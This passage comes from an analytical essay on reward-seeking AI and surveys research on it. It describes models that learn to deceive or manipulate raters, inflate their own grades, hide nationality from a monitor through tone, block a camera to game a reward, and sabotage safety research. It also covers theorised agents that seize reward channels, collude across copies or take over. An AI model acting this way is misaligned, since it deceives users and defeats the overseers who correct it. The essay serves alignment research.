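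In one of the essay's examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI for putting litter in a bin. The AI is presumably thinking about litter and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only train it to press the button more, and it has no history of caring about that. An AI that cares about litter would also foresee that it might end up pressing buttons and leaving litter on the ground, so it has a reason not to press it. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand this.

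Turner rejects the objection that, since training selects agents for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

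The essay is mainly about training methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a separate model of the environment. Turner accepts that some agents could come to care about reward, and expects weaker, secondary desires for it to be common. In a note added in 2025, he concedes that a language model may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning starts, from the text it was trained on, and that training on human feedback could well strengthen them. He now treats this as a question for experiments.

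Even if Turner is right, the reward channel isn't necessarily safe. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarked that the litter-collecting AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. The rock-collecting agent avoided the user for the same reason. An agent can therefore have a reason to seize the reward channel even if it doesn't care about reward.

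Cohen's main reply, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, concerns agents that have to succeed at unfamiliar tasks. For example, an agent that plays each of a series of new video games 50 times must work out early what raises the score, then do more of it, if it is to do well. Cohen thinks this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that learned to do it in new games would find it useful elsewhere. He accepts that an agent could become superhuman at one fixed game, such as chess, by wanting to win and never thinking about reward.

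Turner's side also points out that most people don't organise their lives around the brain's reward signals. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because we are born with many instincts, including sexual attraction. He suspects that some of these instincts work against shortcuts to pleasure.

Another critic responded to the video game example by saying that a player can use the score to find out what counts as success without wanting a score that comes from cheating. An agent's deeper reasons for pursuing reward do seem to matter here. Cohen had said that they don't, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wants to enter the White House to predict that he would be arrested if he tried. But someone who uses a thermometer to keep a baby's room warm will not hold a match under it, even though they spend all winter trying to keep the reading up. An agent that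 follows the score only because it indicates success should stop following it once it knows that the score is false.

Cohen's case is therefore strongest for agents that see their rewards, must learn what to do next from them, and have no other idea of success. A coding agent given a written description of a bug has another idea of success and usually doesn't see its reward. It may still care about reward, but the video game example doesn't show that it must.

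### The button, the video and the wire

Byrnes agrees with Turner that agents don't primarily want the reward signal itself, but he expects them to want something very close to it. He is mainly thinking of a future AI that, like a brain, learns a model of the world, plans with it and keeps learning as it acts. Such an agent comes to value noticeable events that reliably happen just before a reward. In *Reward button alignment*, he considers what would happen if programmers connected the reward function to a physical button on the wall.

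He thinks the agent would want people to press the button if the programmers set things up correctly. The agent must experience a few presses, not just hear about them, much as people become addicted to a drug by taking it. It needs to see each press, perhaps on a video feed, so that it can connect the press with the reward that follows. It should already understand the world fairly well, and any other drives, such as curiosity, should be weaker or absent. A few presses would then be enough, just as a person who has eaten one delicious meal can work out how to book another table and take the bus back to the restaurant.

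People could get useful work from this agent. They might give it an account holding $100,000 and promise to press the button once they can withdraw $1 billion from the account and a year of checking shows that the agent broke no laws. But Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because the agent cares only about the presses. It would manipulate people into pressing the button, or seize the button and keep everyone else away from it, if it could. He can't say exactly what it would do next, but it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it or install more buttons.

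One commenter doubted that the agent would keep wanting this, since human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that addicts have many other desires that compete with their desire for the drug, but that the programmers would have removed the agent's other desires beforehand.

In a separate discussion, another commenter argued that an agent would care about the button itself only at a certain level of intelligence. A very simple agent would enjoy watching videos of someone pressing the button. A smarter one would care about the real button. An agent slightly smarter than that would notice the wire behind the button and care about the wire instead, and then about its own reward circuit.

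Byrnes answered that the agent would soon lose interest in the video, because no reward would follow and it would learn that this wasn't the real thing. Shorting the wire, by contrast, would produce a reward, so if the agent ever tried it, it would want to do it again. But the agent has to decide whether to try it using the values it already has, and those favour the button. By those values, breaking open the wall would destroy the best thing in the world and leave the agent no longer caring about it. He compares this to a person who understands exactly how an addictive drug works and doesn't want to take it.

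The agent's behaviour therefore depends on which link in the chain it cares about.

| What the agent wants | Does a video of a press satisfy it? | Does a robot pressing the real button? | Does shorting the wire? | Does writing the number into the register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To see the button go down | yes | yes, if it can watch | no | no |
| A press of the real button | no | yes | no | no |
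| A signal on the wire | no | yes | yes | no |
| A high number in the register | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The work that earned the presses | no | no | no | no |

An agent that plans ahead and wants any of the first four has a reason to take control of something other than its work, but what it would take control of depends on which one it wants. Encrypting the register would stop an agent that wanted to write to it, but an agent that wanted button presses would not have tried to. Guarding the button would not stop an agent that was satisfied with a screen. What the agent wants could also change during training. By Byrnes's account, an agent that wanted presses and accidentally shorted the wire would start to want the signal on the wire, so early accidents matter as well as the original design.

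*Reward button alignment* also considers hiding the button. The agent writes an email and presses "send". People then pause the agent, read and score the email, and deliver the reward as they restart the agent. From the agent's point of view, the reward comes immediately after it sends the email, with no button or approving face in between. It should then find sending a good email satisfying in itself, the way hungry people enjoy food.

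This removes the most obvious thing for the agent to seize, but Byrnes still expects it to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there. As with the agent that wants to write correct code, that seems to depend on whether it wants only its current email to be good or wants to send as many good emails as possible over the coming years.

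## Preferences about raters' judgments

Anyone with access to the right computer can write a number into a register, but a rater has to reach a judgment, which an agent can influence in many ways, some of them honest. The rater may also notice the attempt to influence them. A person who catches the calendar agent lying about its tests will read its next patch more carefully, although a fresh copy of a model rater won't have that reason for caution.

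### Ways to get a good rating

The calendar agent could get approval by repairing the library well. It could also make a poor patch look careful, or control what the rater finds out by leaving a failed test out of its summary. It could change what the rater wants, for instance by persuading the team that speed matters more than leap years. It could also pressure the rater or arrange for a more lenient one. Which of these would satisfy an agent that "only wants approval" depends on the kind of approval it wants.

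| What the agent does | It wants sincere approval | It wants any approval | It wants a high recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does better work | yes | yes | yes |
| Makes poor work look good | yes, if the rater believes it | yes | yes |
| Hides or invents evidence | yes, if the rater believes it | yes | yes |
| Changes what the rater wants | yes | yes | yes |
| Threatens or bribes the rater | no | yes | yes |
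| Finds a more lenient rater | only if it doesn't mind whose approval it gets | only if it doesn't mind whose approval it gets | yes |
| Writes in the score itself | no | no | yes |

Wanting a rater's sincere approval rules out threats and forged scores, but not much else. An agent with this preference could still deceive the rater, because a rater who has been fooled still approves sincerely. To rule out deception, the agent would have to want *informed* approval, which the rater would still give after learning everything relevant.

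An agent that wants informed approval can still influence the rater. It could spend a month honestly persuading the team to care less about leap years. The team would then approve the patch knowing exactly what it does, though they would have rejected it a month earlier. Whether the agent has cheated depends on whether the team's earlier or later preferences count.

### Which Bob should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. The usual model has one reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. They replace it with a family of functions

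R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning any beliefs, preferences or emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same person might therefore score the same action differently on Monday and Friday, and someone has to decide which score to use.

In their main example, a recommender system can leave a user called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his ordinary self. The two Bobs give these scores:

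| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the system acts five times.

| Whose scores count | Total for always leaving him alone | Total for always showing the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start, for every step | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | 300 |
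| Bob as he is at the end, for every step | 50 | 500 |

Bob's earlier preferences favour leaving him alone, while his later ones favour turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring each step by his preferences at that step also favours changing him, because he objects once (−100) and is then pleased four times. With only two steps, leaving him alone would be better, since it would score 20 and changing him would score 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for changes that are predictable and permanent. If the changed person can give a higher average score per step than the unchanged one ever would, an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to make the change.

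They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the middle row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Standard training of chat models on human feedback is closer to the last row, because people judge an answer after reading it, so their judgment reflects any effect the answer had on them.

The first row can serve people badly, though it may seem obviously right because it resembles the earlier remedy for reward tampering, in which an agent judges the future by its current reward function. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, then under the first row the system will try to keep him that way, and to change him back if he ever loses interest. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial wish will push him to become one, and will keep pushing even after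 he dislikes the life.

We also can't tell from the scores which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same scores, in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want the nudge then, but is glad of it once she feels energised. Many people who side with the earlier Bob will side with the later Diana, so no rule based only on the scores can match their judgments in both cases.

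The paper compares eight rules for choosing whose scores count. Each either encourages bad influence in some example or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious rule accepts a course of action only if every version of the person that the agent could bring about likes it at least as much as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only option this rule accepts is doing nothing.

Making the agent short-sighted isn't a complete answer, because a system that looks only one step ahead will use clickbait, which gets more engagement now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it for that reason.

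### What models learned from ratings

These examples show when an agent that aims for approval would have a reason to influence people. Several experiments have trained language models on ratings that the models could raise by influencing the raters. In each case, the model may have come to aim for good ratings, or training may just have reinforced habits that happened to earn them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. At first, the main model behaved well in almost all the test situations. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones. Within a few rounds, it had learned to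 encourage users' harmful plans in therapy-like chats and to report that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the therapy users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lying, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so they looked safer than they were.

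Training can explain why the model picked out susceptible users and why it found a new method when the old one stopped working, though both look like signs of a goal. The users' descriptions contained cues about which users would reward which responses, and training reinforced encouragement after those cues. The new booking tactic appeared while training was still going on, and the filter had left conversations of that kind among the well-rated examples. These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model didn't need a long plan.

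Williams and colleagues also asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, often while openly accepting manipulation as the means. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive. The researchers doubt that such text reliably shows how a model reached its answer. A better test would be to change, after training, what the model believes its rater likes and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Researchers have since done this with other models.

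In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people rather than the simulated users of that study. They hired 35 people to check answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to check programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

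| Task and source of the training reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs they accepted, before | Wrong outputs they accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, a model of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, a model of judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. Their wrong answers became more consistent and made better use of invented or selective evidence, and their wrong programs became harder to read. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

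In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate human evaluators. A pilot study had shown that the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that pass simple tests, and some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators later wrote. A habit explains this well, without assuming that the model wanted to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones far less often.

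### Models that rate themselves and each other

Developers increasingly use models to rate work, sometimes the models' own. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to judge film reviews, do simple arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. In one condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In a second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third, the model's grade was the reward.

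When one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the quality score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. The average grade for summaries exceeded the average quality by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, and by about 0.55 when it didn't. So more than half of this inflation was overconfidence that was present even when the grade didn't affect the reward. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward.

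If a top grade always brings a reward of 1 and honest work brings at most r < 1, then giving oneself the top grade is better by at least 1 − r, however far ahead the agent plans. A model doesn't have to work this out to inflate its grades, because the rating is just text it writes and training only has to make it write higher numbers. The result shows that this training setup rewards inflation, but not whether either model cared about approval. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy them, even when the grades don't affect the reward.

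In an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a second model, the monitor, penalises any mention of it. The first model then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

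With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the original applications, the model's decisions became much worse, which showed that it was using nationality.

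In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model got more reward for mentioning nationality. A model trying to please the monitor should have started mentioning it openly, but this one kept hiding it. The researchers think it probably did so because it had tended not to mention nationality even before this training. This is fairly good evidence that the model was acting out of habit.

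In another of their tasks, the model helps to create its own rater by writing tests for a programming problem, which another model scores for correctness. It then writes a program and gets a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to choose, in effect, a lenient rater by writing tests that were correct but trivially easy. It then wrote programs that passed those tests without solving the problem.

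### Approving the action instead of the outcome

Designers might be able to use approval without giving the agent a reason to influence the person who gives it. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent takes whichever action it thinks its overseer would, after careful thought, rate most highly, rather than aiming for an outcome.

As with the calendar agent whose goal was that a rater would approve if asked, the designers have to specify which version of the overseer they mean. They can choose a judge whom the action can't change, such as the overseer a moment before the action or a frozen copy of a rating model. This is like using the first Bob's scores. The agent then has no reason to change the judge's standards, but if the designers keep the same judge for years, the agent may keep serving preferences that people have given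 up. A fixed judge can also be wrong about an action, and a frozen model can't learn from its mistakes when it is fooled.

MONA, which stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, applies a similar idea to training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it. In MONA, the action at step i gets credit only for

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

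where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can therefore learn to do things that pay off later, but only when the overseer can see in advance why they might.

Some invented numbers for the task of writing tests and then a program show the difference.

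| First step | Rating of the tests | Share of the tests that the program then passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because they earn a total reward of 1.8, against 1.5 for the thorough tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, which are 0.9 for the thorough tests and 0.8 for the trivial ones, so it favours the thorough tests even though the rater hasn't realised what the trivial ones are for.

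In the real experiment, the model trained with MONA got less reward than the ordinarily trained model, but its programs did better on separate high-quality tests. In the loan task, the MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. The third task is a small grid world where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one block and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's released data that ordinary training produced this trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never produced it and led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

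Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent trained in the ordinary way can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas with MONA the incentive covers only the current step. But the current step includes the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to make its present action look better than it is. For example, MONA doesn't prevent an agent from flattering the overseer in a single reply, or from writing a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged such programs by penalising length.

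MONA also changes only what training rewards. If a model already has a preference for high ratings next year, perhaps because of earlier training, MONA won't necessarily remove it.

### What the overseer can foresee

Much depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, host Daniel Filan asks what would happen if the rater cared only about whether the tests were correct. Trivial and thorough tests would then get the same rating, and MONA would give the model no reason to avoid the trivial ones. Lindner, who worked on MONA, replies that the model probably wouldn't start out writing trivial tests, and that real overseers would tend to rate the better plan at least slightly higher. The rating model in the experiment seems to have done so, although its instructions mentioned only correctness.

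Filan also raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book and its overseer reads the first paragraph. The overseer correctly predicts that the finished book will sell well, and approves of the paragraph for that reason, but doesn't foresee that the book will be propaganda for AI. In the table above, the equivalent overseer would forecast the totals, see 1.8 against 1.5, and not ask why trivial tests do so well.

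Filan concludes that an overseer is dangerous if they foresee the high reward but not the bad way the agent will get it, and does little harm if they foresee all of the scheme or none of it. Lindner agrees but finds it hard to imagine a person in that position. He thinks it is more likely with a prediction market, where some traders might bet on a good result without caring how it comes about.

Farquhar and colleagues produced this failure on purpose in the loan task by replacing the rater's opinion of each summary with the result of passing the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model. Training still credited only one step, but the model again learned to convey the nationality through its tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Training could no longer change the frozen model, but the summary could still influence its decision.

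The researchers rank six ways of producing the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves only of actions that would help with that. In the second, which the researchers expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent, rather than the overseer, carries on, without watching what the agent does. In the last, the overseer plays out the whole episode and passes on the reward it earned, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

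Overseers' time is expensive, so developers would probably train a model to predict their approval. Heath tried this in the camera task by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict the trick. The difference between their outputs served as the approval. In the best run the agent never used the trick, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted just 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that mostly fails at the task hasn't had much chance to learn the trick either, so this is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

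MONA also limits an agent's ability, because the agent can't learn a brilliant plan from an overseer who sees no merit in it. Farquhar and colleagues, who don't recommend MONA for current systems, give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. Filan thinks the example is less discouraging than it sounds, because Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it. Lindner similarly finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to think of one. Neither had a measurement of how much MONA would reduce ability, and Filan suggested finding out by training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur.

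Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, rejects MONA mainly because he expects it to produce agents that aren't capable enough. Still, he thinks today's training on human feedback is already somewhat like MONA, and that this limits long-term power-seeking. He worries more about any reward that depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and its effects. Punishing an agent for lying looks just like punishing it for "getting caught lying", and no rater catches every lie. He therefore expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying.

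Byrnes is mostly thinking of future systems that get nearly all their ability from reinforcement learning, and none of these experiments tested one. But the problem also applies to the desire for informed approval. Whenever a rater misses a deception that raises the rating, an agent that wants any approval gets more reward than one that wants only informed approval. Training then favours the first agent, even if every rater is trying to reward the second.

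## How strong the pull is and how far it reaches

An agent that wants a high score, makes plans to get one and will accept it by any route has a reason to take control of whatever produces the score, just as an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible (a stock example of a dangerous goal) has a reason to take control of factories and mines. The first agent's reason may be weaker. It might care only about a score that arrives this afternoon, and people can give it the highest possible score using almost no resources, whereas nobody can give the second agent all the paperclips it wants.

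### How long the score has to last

Take a reward channel that pays 1 in each period until it breaks, and let q be the probability that it survives any one period. The agent gets the first payment with probability q, the second with probability q² and so on. Over N periods, it can expect a total of

q + q² + … + q^N = q(1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

The agent could guard the channel by adding a backup power supply or locking out the technician. Suppose this raises q from 0.99 to 0.999.

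| Periods the agent cares about | Expected total, unguarded | Expected total, guarded | Gain from guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 9.47 | 9.95 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95.1 | 32.3 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 632 | 533 |

The guard does the same thing in every row, but the agent gains about 59,000 times as much from it over 1,000 periods as over one. At first the gain grows roughly with the square of the number of periods, because over a longer stretch the agent has more rewards to lose and the channel has more chances to break. If the agent has to give up one period's reward to guard the channel, doing so is worthwhile only if it cares about at least 15 periods.

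None of this depends on the payments being reward. A machine that makes one paperclip per period until it breaks gives the same figures, so an agent that cared only about the next paperclip would have almost no reason to guard the machine. Paperclip agents seem more dangerous partly because people imagine them caring about the distant future. Caring less about later payments also weakens the reason to guard. If each payment counts 90% as much as the one before, guarding adds only about 0.82, even if the periods never end.

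*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), an agent designed to maximise reward only for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types back replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. BoMAI's text can therefore affect the outside world only after its reward for the episode is fixed, so power there is useless to it. But it could still gain from flattering or misleading the operator.

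Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. When the door opens, the rewards are "set in silicon, a famously mutable substrate". BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory ends up holding, rather than what the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, nothing BoMAI has seen rules this out, as in Cohen's later example of the number on the box. With that belief, BoMAI could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

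The proposed remedy is to restrict how much memory a model of the world can use during an episode, so that BoMAI favours models in which everything outside the room stands still until the episode ends. The proof that BoMAI eventually has no incentive to affect the outside world needs a further assumption about these models, and the algorithm would take far too much computing power to run. Even in theory, then, a short horizon protects the outside world only if the agent also believes that its reward is final when the episode ends.

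### One action, one episode or every copy

An agent's horizon depends partly on which rewards it counts as its own. In January 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, which compares several possibilities. The most familiar is an agent that wants reward on the current episode. It would use a bug that let it overwrite the number used in training, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score.

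A second agent cares only about the action it is taking now. In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action in proportion to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as it usually does for language models, an agent that seeks return on the action behaves like one that seeks reward on the episode. They can differ when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose the calendar agent gets one reward for its plan and another for its patch. It could use its last action to improve the patch, which would add 0.3 to the second reward, or to persuade the rater to regrade the plan, which would add 0.5 to the first. An agent that seeks reward on the episode would go for the regrade, while one that seeks return on the action would improve the patch,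 because the plan's reward belongs to an earlier action. Mallen notes that MONA, which credits each action separately, favours seeking return on the action.

The third agent wants influence in deployment, meaning it wants its present habits to guide the model that people put to work. It would give up reward for that. If developers openly offered it a high reward for misbehaving, it would refuse, because it expects them to replace a model that accepts. This makes it harder to catch than the other two. Mallen expects it to care about influence for about as long as a deployment lasts, not decades, but still thinks there is a high risk that it would take over if it became able to, since nobody can replace an AI that has total power.

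For the agent that seeks reward on the episode, the size of the episode matters a great deal. Taking over the world would presumably require many actions, all of them before the reward arrives. If developers reward the agent as soon as it has built one training exercise, it will hardly have time to take over. If it regards a whole year's deployment as one episode, a takeover is a much more plausible way to get a high reward. An episode needn't match a transcript. When developers give a model its own reward for checking its work, the checking is a separate episode, even if it appears in the same transcript as the work. Several transcripts can also share one reward and so form a single episode.

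An AI might cooperate with itself across separate episodes, or even separate actions. With an early action, it could weaken the security of the grading machine so that it could seize the machine with a later one. It would then have to reward the earlier action, even though that action can no longer do anything in return. It wouldn't do so if it cared only about the later action's reward. But an AI in full control of the rewards would give up almost nothing by rewarding earlier help, so Mallen thinks that even slight concern for rewarding it would be enough. The AI might also hold back at any one point and leave the risk of getting caught to other actions or episodes. Mallen finds it hard to predict the outcome and isn't much reassured by that uncertainty.

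All of this assumes the agent has learned to care only about reward on the current episode. It might instead have learned to care about reward in general, including reward for later episodes and for other copies of the same model. The two goals lead to the same behaviour on most training tasks.

Caring only about one's own reward and caring about every copy's reward lead to different behaviour when one copy's reward depends on what it does about another. Suppose developers ask one copy to report whether another has cheated, and reward accurate reports. A copy that cares only about its own reward will report the cheating. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that such copies will willingly inform on each other, which would make them useful as monitors. A copy that cares about every copy's reward might give up its own reward and stay quiet, so that the developers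 don't fix the flaw that allowed the cheating. Training on tasks like this should therefore favour the narrower goal, unless the model learns to hide the broader one.

Alex Meinke, a researcher who studies reward-seeking, objects to expecting the narrower goal. He argues that a model's early training on text may favour goals about the world at large over goals about "this episode". He also mentions an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit its reward sabotaged research on preventing such exploits, apparently so that future copies of itself could get reward easily. The model gained nothing from this on its own episode. Meinke calls this mild evidence.

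His other objection concerns how developers train agents for long tasks. An agent may hand parts of a task to copies of itself. When its transcript grows too long, the agent may have to continue from a summary that the software puts in its place. An agent does better at such tasks if it treats the copies, and its own later stages, as partners. Meinke expects that developers currently do much more of this kind of training than training in which copies compete.

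In tasks of that kind, the copies often share a reward, so by Mallen's definition they all belong to one episode. The training might then produce an agent that is loyal only to whatever shares its reward. But the episode would be larger, and an agent that has learned to treat its copies as partners may keep doing so when their rewards are separate. I don't expect argument alone to settle this, since it depends on how the model represents itself.

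Short episodes can also produce long-term goals in another way. *Two concepts of an episode*, part of a longer work on scheming AIs, treats a goal as reaching beyond the episode if it concerns times later than those the training updates directly respond to. For example, a company might reward a model within minutes for decisions that seem likely to raise the company's long-term profits. If the people judging the decisions are good enough, the model could get the most reward by really aiming for long-term profit.

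A model might also want reward only as a means to another goal, in which case it would look as far ahead as that goal required. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Højmark and colleagues, suggests that current models mostly try to please their graders without any further motive, but concedes that the experiments fit either explanation.

Some people doubt that ordinary use of these models shows much sign of reward-seeking. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptic argues that an agent that always sought reward on the episode would be far less useful than the models people use every day, because it would waste huge amounts of time on strategies that work only in training. Someone replied that other users' experience had been worse. The sceptic's argument counts against an agent that seeks reward in every situation,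 but a model could seek it only when it thinks someone may be grading.

### When the score can't go any higher

A reward register has a maximum value, so if an agent cares about a single reading and the register shows that maximum, nothing more would help. An agent that wants to make paperclips, by contrast, can always use another tonne of steel.

Cohen argues that a maximum score makes much less difference to an agent that wants to keep its score. Once at the maximum, the agent can't raise its score, but it can make losing it less likely. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says the agent would never stop spending energy on stronger defences for its sensors. A fuller version of the argument in The Decoder, a news site, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference among the risks the agent could reduce. On this argument, the agent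 would end up competing with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

The earlier formula shows how much the extra security is worth. Here the agent cares about 1,000 periods and cuts the chance of a breakdown tenfold at each step.

| Chance of a breakdown in each period | Expected total | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.0 | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 631.7 | 532.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 951.6 | 319.9 |
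| 1 in 100,000 | 995.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999.5 | 4.5 |

The total can never exceed 1,000, so each improvement eventually adds less than the one before. But it always adds something, and if the agent has no other use for the energy, even a tiny gain is reason enough to take more. Cohen's conclusion depends on this being safe. Suppose the agent is at 995.0 and could reach 999.5 by seizing a power station, but the attempt has a 1% chance of provoking people to shut the channel down at once. The expected loss is about 10, which outweighs the gain of 4.5, so the agent should leave the power station alone. A much more capable agent might face a risk of only one in a million, and then seizing the station would be worth it.

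If the agent cares about an unlimited number of periods, the gains don't shrink. The expected total is then q/(1 − q), which is 99 when the chance of a breakdown is 1 in 100, 999 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 9,999 when it is 1 in 10,000. Capping the reward in each period does little to restrain such an agent.

If designers made the agent's utility level off, so that very high rewards were worth little more than good ones, the agent would be less tempted to gamble on an enormous reward. Mallen mentions that training might produce a motive like this. But the agent would still prefer a 99.9% chance of a good reward to a 99% chance. To stop it from seeking more certainty, designers would need it to be content with some probability below 100%, and an agent that maximises expected utility always prefers a higher one.

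### Giving the agent what it wants

The maximum also suggests a way to avoid conflict. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers should usually give an AI what it wants if that is easy to provide, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. The essay compares such a preference to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal to eat, but people can be hungry and still be good if they can get food honestly.

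In the essay's example, an AI named Alex wants the training software to calculate an update using a reward of 1. Alex doesn't care whether anyone uses the updated model, so developers can calculate the update and throw the result away. They do this after every task unless they have caught Alex subverting them, and they add a small bonus for good work.

To find out how much to pay, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, for instance, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If the 99% chance doesn't come off, the AI gets some neutral outcome, such as an average reward. They adjust the payment until the AI is indifferent. On a scale where the neutral outcome is 0 and the best cheap outcome is 1, the payment is then worth 0.99. If t is how likely the AI thinks it is that the developers will really pay, and p is its chance of taking over successfully,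 it should cooperate as long as

p < 0.99 × t

An AI that is 95% sure of being paid would rebel only if its chance of success were above 94%. If it were only 50% sure, a chance just under 50% would be enough. The developers' reputation for keeping promises therefore matters more than a slightly larger payment.

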